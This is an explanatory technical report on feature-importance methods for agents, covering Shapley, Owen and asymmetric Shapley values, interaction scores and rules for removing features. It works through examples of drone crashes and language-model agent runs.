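# Feature importance for agents: attributing decisions and outcomes to observations, actions and disturbances

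## Agents, trajectories and importance scores

Feature importance methods, also called feature attribution methods, explain a computer model's result by giving each part of the input a score, a number for how much that part contributed. Researchers developed these methods mainly for models that take one input and return one output, such as a program that reads a patient's record and returns a diagnosis. An agent repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. The controller of a drone is an agent, and so is a language model that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and pays a refund. People who build or test agents want scores for single decisions (how much did the airspeed reading contribute to this turn?) and for the outcomes of whole runs (how much did an early gust contribute to the crash?).

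### The agent loop

Engineers who test autonomous systems in simulation have to control every source of chance, and their notation keeps the parts of the loop well apart. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, describe one step as follows. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, its full condition at that moment. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, often a partial or noisy view of the state. Its policy $\pi$, usually a trained network, turns the observation into an action $a_t$ or into a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to the next state. At all three points a disturbance $x_t$ can enter, meaning a random or external input that the agent does not choose:

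$$o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, x_t),$$

where $\sim$ marks a random draw. So a disturbance may corrupt the sensor, jitter the agent's own choice or push the vehicle. For ships, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives weather loads, sensor noise and hostile actors as examples.

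A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, $\tau = (s_1, o_1, a_1, x_1, \ldots, s_T, o_T, a_T, x_T)$. Failure is a property of the whole trajectory. Delecki and colleagues compute a number from $\tau$ and count the run as a failure when that number passes a threshold. For a pendulum that a controller must keep upright, the number is the size of the pendulum's angle from the vertical.

The same scheme fits language-model agents with small changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents a run as a series of actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. Shah defines the state at a step as the exact text from which the model decides: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the message history. In control theory, this text is the agent's observations so far rather than the state, because the state includes the customer's real order, which is in a database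 outside the text. Much of the reinforcement-learning literature assumes that the agent observes the full state, so the policy can be written as $\pi(a \mid s)$.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards, numbers that the environment returns after each action. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

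where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Two functions summarise what to expect. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses an example in which a self-driving car follows road signs through two junctions. Each turn gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination gives 10, and there is no discounting. The car's policy is to turn right at the first junction and left at the second, so $V$ is 8 at the first and 9 at the second. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so $Q$ is 8 for either. At the second, $Q$ is 9 for left and −1 for right, because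 a right turn leaves the map and ends the run. Only the second junction has a wrong turn, and identifying it requires $Q$ because $V$ is similar at both junctions.

### Four choices behind every score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that each one simulates the removal of features and measures what changes. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the effects. Covert and colleagues could take the features as given, such as the columns of a patient's record. An agent's run does not come divided into features, so the analyst must also choose what counts as one, which makes four choices in all.

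In an analysis of a drone crash, the target is the quantity to explain, such as whether the drone crashed or its chance of crashing. The features are the parts of the run that receive scores, such as single sensor readings, whole gusts or the agent's own actions. The removal rule specifies how to represent a feature's absence, for example by replacing a gust with still air. The scoring rule turns the resulting changes in the target into one number per feature.

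These choices are largely independent. Occlusion, one of the older methods for images, removes inputs one at a time by setting them to zero. SHAP, probably the best-known method, averages over other values the missing inputs might have had and then applies the Shapley value. Both explain a single prediction. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining such parts. Two analyses of the same crash can therefore disagree because of any of the four choices. The statement "the gust scored 0.3" has no definite meaning until all four are known.

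### Three scoring rules

Let $y$ be the target and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ the numerical values of the features. The gradient score of feature $i$ is the slope of the target in that direction:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}.$$

Gradient-based scores measure how the output responds to an infinitely small change in an input, rather than to its removal. Gradients take little compute for a neural network, which is why saliency maps use them to show which inputs most affect the network's output. But a gradient only describes the effect of changes close to the current input. If a policy already assigns 99.9% probability to an action, every gradient may be close to zero, including that of the reading that made the probability so high. Gradients also depend on units, so switching an altimeter from metres to kilometres multiplies its gradient by a thousand.

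For the other two rules, let $N$ be the set of all features and $y(C)$ the target when only the features in $C$ are present and the removal rule has replaced the rest. The leave-one-out score removes one feature and keeps all the others:

$$L_i = y(N) - y(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This requires one evaluation per feature plus one for the original. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents that deletes or neutralises one event in the history, reruns the agent from that point and subtracts the new utility from the old.

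A policy's output, as *ReShap* (2026) points out, depends on its features jointly, and removing them singly can miss this. The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. Its inventor, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With features as the players, imagine adding them one by one in a random order and noting how far each moves the target on arrival. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders:

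$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,y(C \cup \{i\}) - y(C)\,\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Passing a motion requires a majority, which any two parties can form but no single party can. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, so party C has as much voting power as each of the larger parties. Leave-one-out would score all three at zero when they vote together, since the motion would still pass if any one of them were removed.

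Shapley values satisfy four conditions, or axioms, and no other rule satisfies all four:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between the target with every feature present and the target with none.
- Linearity: if the target is a weighted sum of two quantities, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect, whichever others are present, get the same score.
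- Nullity: a feature that never changes the target gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three conditions as stated here, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the total equally among all features meets those three conditions but still rewards a feature that does nothing, such as the colour of the drone's paint. The confusion probably goes back to Shapley's original list, which had only three axioms. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his efficiency axiom was stronger. It required that if a group of players determines every payoff by itself, that group receives the whole sum, which leaves nothing for the other players.

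The axioms constrain only how credit is divided among the features, not the numbers $y(C)$, which come from the removal rule. They also don't limit the amount of computation, which grows quickly because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. For example, three components of wind over 200 time steps make 600 features. In practice, analysts sample random orders of the features and accept some statistical error.

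### A sensor bias and two gusts

Suppose a drone with a biased sensor meets two gusts and crashes. It crashes if the sensor is biased and there is at least one gust, and otherwise it lands safely. The target is 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe landing. Removing the bias means using an unbiased sensor, and removing a gust means replacing it with still air.

Leave-one-out takes three more runs. The drone lands without the bias, so the bias scores 1. The bias and the second gust are enough to crash the drone without the first gust, so the first gust scores 0. The second gust scores 0 for the same reason.

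To compute the Shapley values, we add the three conditions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and note which addition turns a safe flight into a crash.

| Order of arrival | Crash begins with |
|---|---|
| bias, gust 1, gust 2 | gust 1 |
| bias, gust 2, gust 1 | gust 2 |
| gust 1, bias, gust 2 | bias |
| gust 2, bias, gust 1 | bias |
| gust 1, gust 2, bias | bias |
| gust 2, gust 1, bias | bias |

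The bias completes the crash in four orders of six and each gust in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. (Merging the gusts into a single feature would change them.)

Removing both gusts saves the drone, so the leave-one-out zeros don't show that the gusts were harmless. Each zero means only that removing one gust while the other keeps blowing doesn't change the outcome. The 1/6 is an average over several experiments, not the result of any single one, and it is above zero because adding a gust sometimes changes the outcome.

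A yes-or-no crash outcome has no useful gradient, but the probability of a crash does. If the three conditions occur independently with probabilities $p_b$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that probability is $p_b(p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2)$. When all three probabilities are 1, its slopes with respect to them are 1, 0 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Averaging the slopes as the three probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley values. So in this example the Shapley value is the gradient averaged over the whole path from "nothing present" to "everything present", rather than the gradient at its end.

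The leave-one-out scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the crash had required both the bias and a single gust, each would score 1 and the total would be 2. Shah found the same problem in a synthetic agent run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The effects of redrawing single steps added up to more than the true total. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91.

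### One decision or many

The scores for the drone apply to one flight. Covert and colleagues call explanations of a single prediction local and explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset global. The usual way to get a global explanation is to average local ones. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define a global Shapley value as the mean of the local values. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) similarly averages gradients to rank the inputs on which a network relies most.

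Averaging signed scores can hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative scores cancel. In the road-sign example, the arrow on the sign adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 from it at the second. The car passes both junctions equally often, so the arrow's average score is zero, although it helps determine both turns. Some cancellation is unavoidable when the baseline is the policy's own average behaviour, because differences from that average balance out, and so must the scores that divide them up, taken together. Averaging absolute values preserves the magnitude of the scores but loses their sign.

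A feature's average importance score also depends on which situations are included in the average. For a classifier, these come from a dataset that exists before the model does. An agent's situations depend on its own actions, so retraining it can change a feature's average score even if the old and new policies treat most of the states they both visit in the same way.

### How agents differ from classifiers

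An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's output for one image has no effect on the next image. When a drone banks left, its camera shows a different scene, and all its later observations depend partly on that decision. Removing an early feature may therefore alter all the later ones, and the analyst has to decide whether to let the agent react to the change. A language-model agent's features also vary in type. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) contrasts the single input of ordinary attribution with a history that mixes user messages, the agent's own replies, tool results, memories and system instructions.

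Many policies choose at random among likely actions, so a rerun with one feature changed may end differently each time. Shah therefore reruns an altered step many times and reports the change in the probability of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

Later decisions can also undo the effects of earlier steps. If a gust pushes the drone off course and the controller steers back, the gust can have a large effect on the next action but none on the landing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates a step's direct effect, with all later actions held as they were, from its total effect, with later steps free to respond. This distinction doesn't arise in a single pass through a network, because no later decisions are made. In an agent's run, a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, solely because it changed a later action.

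A step's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through later steps can also cancel. In Mahale's test case, a retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, a later tool call copies that result 90% of the time and inverts it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two numbers. In a run where both were 1, redrawing the retrieval and rerunning the tool call with its randomness held fixed, so that it still copies, lowers the expected outcome by 0.50, half directly and half through the tool call. But in the 10% of runs where the tool call inverts the result, the outcome is 1/2 whatever the retrieval returned. The retrieval's total effect is then exactly zero, while its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. More reruns would not change the zero, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the retrieval had done nothing.

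## Choosing and grouping the features

The example above defined three features for the drone, but a real flight offers many more candidates. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Nabil and Song (2020) trained a quadrotor in simulation to fly through a field of stones to a goal 70 metres away. Ten times a second, its policy receives a depth image, whose pixels hold distances, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, its horizontal and vertical speed, and its rate of turn. The policy then sets a forward speed, a climb speed and a rate of turn. In one test flight, the drone reached the goal at step 160, after about 16 seconds.

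### What can count as a feature

Scores over state variables show which physical conditions a result depended on, whether or not the drone sensed them. If the drone hits a stone that never appeared in its camera, the crash can be partly attributed to the stone's position but not to any pixel. Scores over observations show which information led to an action. The difference matters when a sensor is wrong. If the drone is 2 metres from a stone but its depth image shows 6 metres, the drone acts on the 6-metre reading, while the collision depends on the actual distance. He and colleagues call their six numbers state features, but this report calls them observations because the policy receives them as inputs.

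The scores for these inputs changed during a flight. At the start, the drone was not yet facing the goal, and it slowed down and turned right mainly because of the angle to the goal. At step 53 it slowed, climbed and turned right again, but the image contributed most, and that contribution appeared on a heat map at the edge of a stone. Over 20 flights, the angle to the goal was the most important input for turning.

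If a policy uses only current readings, an earlier image scores zero for the present action when those readings are held fixed. A drone with memory, however, might swerve around a stone that left the camera's view two seconds ago. Scoring past observations can trace the swerve to the images that showed the stone. An analyst can also score the numbers stored in the memory, but these are rarely interpretable. In a language-model agent, the message history serves as its memory.

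Scores over actions show which of the drone's own decisions led to an outcome. With three commands per step, the 160-step flight contains 480 commands, including the climb at step 53. If that climb is the target, it can't also be a feature, though earlier commands can.

Scores over disturbances show which outside events, such as a gust at step 50, led to an outcome. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats the vehicle and its environment as fixed, so the sequence of disturbances determines the sequence of states. Under that assumption, the disturbances account for every difference between two runs, including differences in what the drone saw and did.

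An analyst can treat everything that happened at one time step as a single feature. The scores then show when the outcome was decided. Step 53 might have the highest score, for example, but that score wouldn't show whether the wind, the camera or the policy was responsible.

### From single readings to groups

Five variables recorded over 40 steps make 200 features, which have $2^{200}$ subsets, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Sampling avoids evaluating them all, but it doesn't help with redundancy. Removing one reading of 40 rarely changes anything, because the readings just before and after it contain almost the same information. Leave-one-out can therefore give every reading of a sensor a score near zero, even if the drone could not have flown without that sensor.

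Merging each variable's 40 readings into one feature leaves 5 features and 32 subsets, and the scores show which sensor mattered over the whole run. To show when something mattered instead, all five variables can be merged within windows of five steps, which leaves 8 features and 256 subsets. For images, the natural group is an object. The image features that He and colleagues scored were patterns their network had learned, which didn't match objects neatly. One pattern covered both edges of the stone and contributed most to slowing down, while another covered the stone and some of the ground and contributed to the climb. Scoring the stone as a single object would combine these contributions.

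A configuration is the combination of conditions that the tester fixes for a whole run before it starts, such as the weather, the starting position and the layout of obstacles. In the quadrotor's training, the stones and the direction of the goal were random, so each draw was a new configuration. A configuration's score helps explain why one run ended differently from another, but it can't be used to identify which moment within a run mattered. The parts of a configuration often matter only in combination. For example, a wind from the west may be harmless unless there is a stone to the east of the drone's path. Scoring the configuration as one feature captures this combined effect, but doesn't show the tester which part to change.

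### Grouping changes the scores

In the opening example, the two gusts scored 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, and the bias scored 2/3. Suppose we merge the gusts into one feature, "wind". The crash requires both the wind and the bias, so each completes it in one of the two possible orders and scores 1/2. The wind's share rises and the bias's falls, although the flight, the target and the removal rule are the same. The leave-one-out score changes even more, from 0 for each gust to 1 for the merged wind, because removing both gusts saves the drone but removing only one does not.

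Merging the gusts raised the wind's share because either gust, together with the bias, was enough to cause the crash. If the crash had required both gusts and the bias, each of the three features would have scored 1/3. The wind's total would then have been 2/3, and merging the gusts would have lowered it to 1/2. Grouping makes no difference when the features' effects add up.

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) measured how much the grouping of features can change the credit they receive in a language model. The model chose between two flights in 16 versions of a question, and Mohammadi used Shapley values to divide credit for its answer among the parts of the prompt. When every word was a separate feature, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit, measured by absolute value. Grouping the words into ten phrases raised this to 40.8%,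 partly because each price or time now shared a feature with the words around it. The figure was 64.7% when the four prices and times were separate features and all other words were merged into one. Positive and negative contributions within the merged words could then cancel, which made the rest of the prompt look less important.

An analyst could therefore make the prices look minor or dominant without changing the model or the question. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) advises against comparing scores across groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. It recommends merging features only if people would naturally interpret or remove them together.

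### Owen values

Merging the gusts hides how much each contributed. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keeps the individual scores while respecting groups that the analyst fixes in advance. It averages a feature's effect only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. Let the groups be $G_1, \ldots, G_m$, with feature $i$ in $G_k$. Let $H$ be any set of the other groups and $U_H$ all the features in them. Then the Owen value is

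$$\omega_i = \sum_{H}\;\sum_{K \subseteq G_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G_k|-|K|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\,\bigl[\,y(U_H \cup K \cup \{i\}) - y(U_H \cup K)\,\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the Shapley weight for orders of groups, and the second is the weight for orders within the feature's own group.

For the drone, grouping the gusts rules out the two orders in which the bias comes between them. The bias completes the crash in two of the four remaining orders, and each gust completes it in one.

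| Method | Bias | Gust 1 | Gust 2 | Both gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, gusts separate | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Shapley, gusts merged | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| Owen, gusts grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The Owen values of the gusts add up to the Shapley value of the merged wind. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) points out that this holds in general, so an analyst can report a score for a whole event and then divide it exactly among the event's features.

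Owen values do not preserve symmetry between features in different groups. Suppose a drone crashes if at least two of its three altimeters fail, and all three fail. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the analyst groups two of the altimeters because they come from the same manufacturer, the Owen values are 1/2 for each of those two and 0 for the third. The third can no longer be added between the other two, the only position from which it could complete the crash. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) recommends Owen values whenever features have a group structure. This example suggests a narrower rule, because the zero makes sense only if the two grouped altimeters would fail together.

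Owen values also take less computation than Shapley values. For six features in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, *ShapBPT* (2026) gives the Owen value of feature 1 as a weighted sum of eight effects, whereas the Shapley value requires 32. A single level of groups isn't enough for long runs. With five sensors of 40 readings each, one reading's Owen value still involves $2^4 \times 2^{39}$ effects, almost nine trillion. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the method to several levels, from large regions of an image down to pixels. Splitting each sensor's record into halves, the halves into quarters and so on would reduce the number of effects to at most 1,024.

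*Shapley Sets* (2023) finds the groups automatically by separating the target into parts that don't interact. This removes the arbitrary choice of groups, but it wouldn't help with the drone, because the bias and the gusts all interact and would form one group with a score of 1. Long runs may often have the same problem, because an early event can change the effect of almost everything after it.

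### Interaction scores for pairs

An interaction score measures how much the effect of one feature depends on another. For features $i$ and $j$, with the features in $C$ already present, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = y(C \cup \{i,j\}) - y(C \cup \{i\}) - y(C \cup \{j\}) + y(C).$$

The interaction between two features is positive if their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the sets $C$ that contain neither feature, with weights $|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!/(n-1)!$.

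In the opening example, the interaction between the two gusts is 0 when the bias is absent. It is −1 when the bias is present, because the second gust then adds nothing to the effect of the first. The average is −1/2. The interaction between the bias and either gust is +1/2. The signs show that the gusts are substitutes and that each depends on the bias, which the individual scores of 2/3 for the bias and 1/6 for each gust don't show.

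Interactions can also reveal effects that single scores miss. Suppose two opposite gusts hit the drone at the same moment. Either alone would push it into a wall, but together they cancel and the drone flies on. Each gust raises the crash target by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0, but the interaction is −2. But pairwise scores require large tables. The 200 features of the five-variable record form 19,900 pairs, and scoring effects that depend on three features together requires even larger tables.

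### Encoding

The same information can enter a policy in different forms, and the form affects the importance scores even when the policy's behaviour is the same. Suppose a drone is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its goal, so the distance is 50 metres, and its policy sets the speed in metres per second to a tenth of the distance. If a coordinate is removed by setting it to zero, the speed is 0 with neither coordinate, 3 with only the eastward one, 4 with only the northward one and 5 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for east and 3 for north. If the inputs are instead distance and angle, as in the quadrotor of He and colleagues, distance scores 5 and angle scores 0. Rotating the map so that one axis runs through the drone and the goal also gives scores of 5 and 0.

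Duplicated sensors have an effect similar to that of the two gusts. Suppose a drone brakes when it is flying fast and its rangefinder reports an obstacle. Speed and the rangefinder each score 1/2. An engineer then adds a second rangefinder, and the drone now brakes when it is flying fast and either rangefinder reports an obstacle. When both report one, speed scores 2/3 and each rangefinder scores 1/6. The backup lowers the rangefinders' total from 1/2 to 1/3 and gives each a leave-one-out score of 0, although the drone relies on range measurements as much as before.

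Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found similar changes in ordinary classifiers. They kept an income classifier fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the median of one of 12 age ranges. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. They also warn that when a category is split into several yes-or-no columns, an explanation can credit someone both for being a non-smoker and for not being a smoker. A drone's flight mode, encoded as separate columns for hover, cruise and land, would have the same problem. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores to estimate the category's total effect.

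### One influence, several features

Another kind of double counting arises when one feature causes another. Suppose a rare sensor glitch makes a drone detect a stone that isn't there, and the drone swerves into a tree. The glitch is a disturbance, the false reading is an observation, and the swerve is an action. Assume each always leads to the next, the swerve always ends in a crash, and none of this happens without a glitch.

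If the analyst fills in absent features with values that fit the ones present, knowing any one of the three is enough to predict the crash. The feature that comes first in an order gets all the credit, so each scores 1/3. Adding the motor command as a fourth feature would lower the glitch's score to 1/4, even though the flight is the same. If the analyst instead removes features while holding the others at their recorded values, the swerve scores 1 and the glitch 0, because only the swerve affects the crash directly.

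A simple way to avoid this is to score only one link of the chain, such as the disturbances. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep all the features but restrict the orders. They give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[\,y(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - y(P_i^\pi)\,\bigr],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To trace a result to its root causes, Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. For the glitch, this leaves one order, and the glitch scores 1 and the other two 0.

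Later links still receive credit for what they add. Suppose the policy is random and swerves after only 60% of false readings. In a run where it does swerve, the glitch alone implies a crash probability of 0.6, the reading adds nothing, and the swerve raises the probability to 1. The asymmetric scores are therefore 0.6 for the glitch, 0 for the reading and 0.4 for the swerve. With the same removal rule, the ordinary Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

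The reverse order, with effects before causes, measures what a cause adds once its known effects are accounted for. Frye and colleagues used this order to test for discrimination in artificial college admissions data. When gender affected admission only through the choice of department, gender's score was about zero if department was placed before gender. The score was no longer zero when they added a hidden referral system that favoured men. The same order could separate a gust's direct push on a drone from its influence through the drone's reaction.

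Frye and colleagues used time order to compute asymmetric Shapley values for a network trained to detect seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps. Ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole recording, while the asymmetric ones fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Part of the difference may come from the removal rule, which also differed between the two sets of scores. But Frye and colleagues also checked the asymmetric scores independently by training separate classifiers on recordings cut off at each step. The accuracy of these classifiers closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores.

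Ordering features by time can give different scores from ordering them by cause. In the opening example, none of the three features causes another, so causal order allows every ordering and the scores remain 2/3 for the bias and 1/6 for each gust. The bias is present from take-off, so strict time order allows only the ordering bias, gust 1, gust 2. The first gust then scores 1 and the bias 0, because the bias did no harm until that gust arrived.

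Asymmetric Shapley values keep efficiency, linearity and nullity but give up symmetry, so they aren't unique, and any choice of weights satisfies the three remaining axioms. The analyst has to justify the order of the features from knowledge of the system, and Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal assumption cancels the benefit. The knowledge can be incomplete, since the software package described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial order, in which some features aren't ordered relative to each other. Even with the right order, a low score doesn't mean that a link is a poor place to intervene. The false reading scored 0 because the glitch already predicted it, but a filter that rejected the reading would have prevented the crash.

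## What it means to remove a feature

Removing a gust from the simulated drone was easy because still air is an obvious alternative to wind. Most of a policy's inputs have no such alternative. The drone's network calculates a turn from a depth image and six numbers, and it can't run if one of the numbers is missing. Beechey and colleagues point out that a policy defines the agent's behaviour only for complete inputs. An analyst who asks what the drone would do without its angle to the goal therefore has to define that behaviour.

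### Substitutes for a missing input

The mildest substitute for a feature's value is a slightly different value, as in gradient scores. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to trained agents, averaging the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input. These copies stay close to inputs the agent is familiar with, but they still contain the feature's information. If the angle to the goal changes from 40 degrees to 41, it still indicates which way the drone should turn.

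A fixed baseline replaces the feature with one chosen value. Zero is a common choice but often a bad one, because it usually means something. For the quadrotor, an angle of zero means that the goal is straight ahead, a distance of zero means that the drone has arrived, and a depth image full of zeros means that an obstacle is touching the lens. Using the mean causes a different problem, because it leaves average values unchanged. In a linear model that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses as an example, a person of average height therefore gets a score of zero for height. Image methods often blur a region instead. Covert and colleagues don't count this as full removal, because the blurred image still depends on the original pixels and large objects such as mountains remain visible.

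Other rules draw many substitutes from recorded data and average the results. Let $f$ be the policy's output, $z$ the current input, $C$ the set of known features, $\bar C$ the missing ones and $Z$ a random recorded input. The marginal rule draws the missing values without regard to the known ones:

$$y_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z_C, Z_{\bar C})\bigr].$$

All the missing values come from the same recorded input, so they fit each other but may not fit the known values. A cruder version draws each missing value separately, which produces impossible combinations more often, but the analysts in the study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated it the clearest.

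The conditional rule draws only from inputs that match the known features:

$$y_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Z) \mid Z_C = z_C\bigr].$$

To remove a feature from an agent's input, Beechey and colleagues replace it with values from states that the agent visits under its own policy and that match the known features. If the analyst hides the depth image of a slow-moving drone, the substitutes come from other moments when the drone was moving slowly. Beechey and colleagues then average the policy's outputs over these substitutes. They prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, this average is the closest to the original policy in mean squared error.

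The analyst could also train a new policy without the feature. The new policy would learn to act without that input, but it would be a different agent. Training may fail to converge when the agent sees only part of the state, and if the original policy was suboptimal, the new one may not resemble it. Retraining therefore shows how useful a feature is for the task rather than how the existing agent uses it. It also takes a lot of computation, since Shapley values for the quadrotor's image and six numbers would require 128 policies, counting the original. Replacing the missing value with a special marker takes less computation, but an agent trained without the marker has not learned to treat it as "unknown".

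A language model accepts inputs of different lengths, so an analyst can delete part of a text instead of replacing it. The remaining text may no longer be well formed, however, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) warns. If an analyst deletes a tool's result from an agent's history, the history then contains a call with no result, and the agent may call the tool again. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several ways of removing words from the inputs of text classifiers, using the classifiers' accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the altered texts were. For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, it recommends replacing words with a mask symbol or hiding them from the network's attention, rather than cutting them out. Training the classifiers on texts with missing parts made the altered texts much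 more familiar to them, whichever removal method the researchers used.

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem because training never corrected the model's output on them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever a picture has many random black pixels. If an analyst removes pixels by blacking them out, the importance scores for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency. The same problem affects tests of explanations. When performance drops after a removal, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input, and *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) notes that the two are hard to tell apart without retraining.

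### Marginal or conditional?

Researchers have argued about these two rules since 2019. The disagreement appears even in a model with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the values 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the current input is (1, 1).

| | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
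| Target with only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 0 | 0.25 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the target rises to 1. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ still varies freely and the target stays at 0.5.

The example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who defend the marginal rule. They separate the real quantities from the numbers that a program receives. The real quantities may depend on each other in complicated ways, but inside the computer each input is simply a cause of the output. Anyone can set the input $x_2$ to 1 and leave $x_1$ alone, and the output won't respond. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets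 rather than observes,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_C = x_C)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal rule. The score of 0.25 for an unused input seems to violate nullity, but that axiom applies to the target $y(C)$, and under the conditional rule learning $x_2$ does change $y(C)$. The axiom gives no protection to features that $f$ ignores.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten measurements, yet the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model relies on a forbidden feature. They also show that the conditional rule can give all features equal scores when data is sparse. This happens when no other record shares any of the current readings exactly, because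 each reading alone then singles out the current input. A drone's continuous readings would often have this problem. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match must be.

The case for the conditional rule is that the marginal rule feeds the model inputs that never occur, here (0, 1) and (1, 0). This does no harm when $f = x_1$. But if the policy is $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ instead, it still behaves exactly the same in every situation that occurs, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The conditional scores at (1, 1) are still 0.25 each, whereas the marginal scores are now 5.5 and −5.

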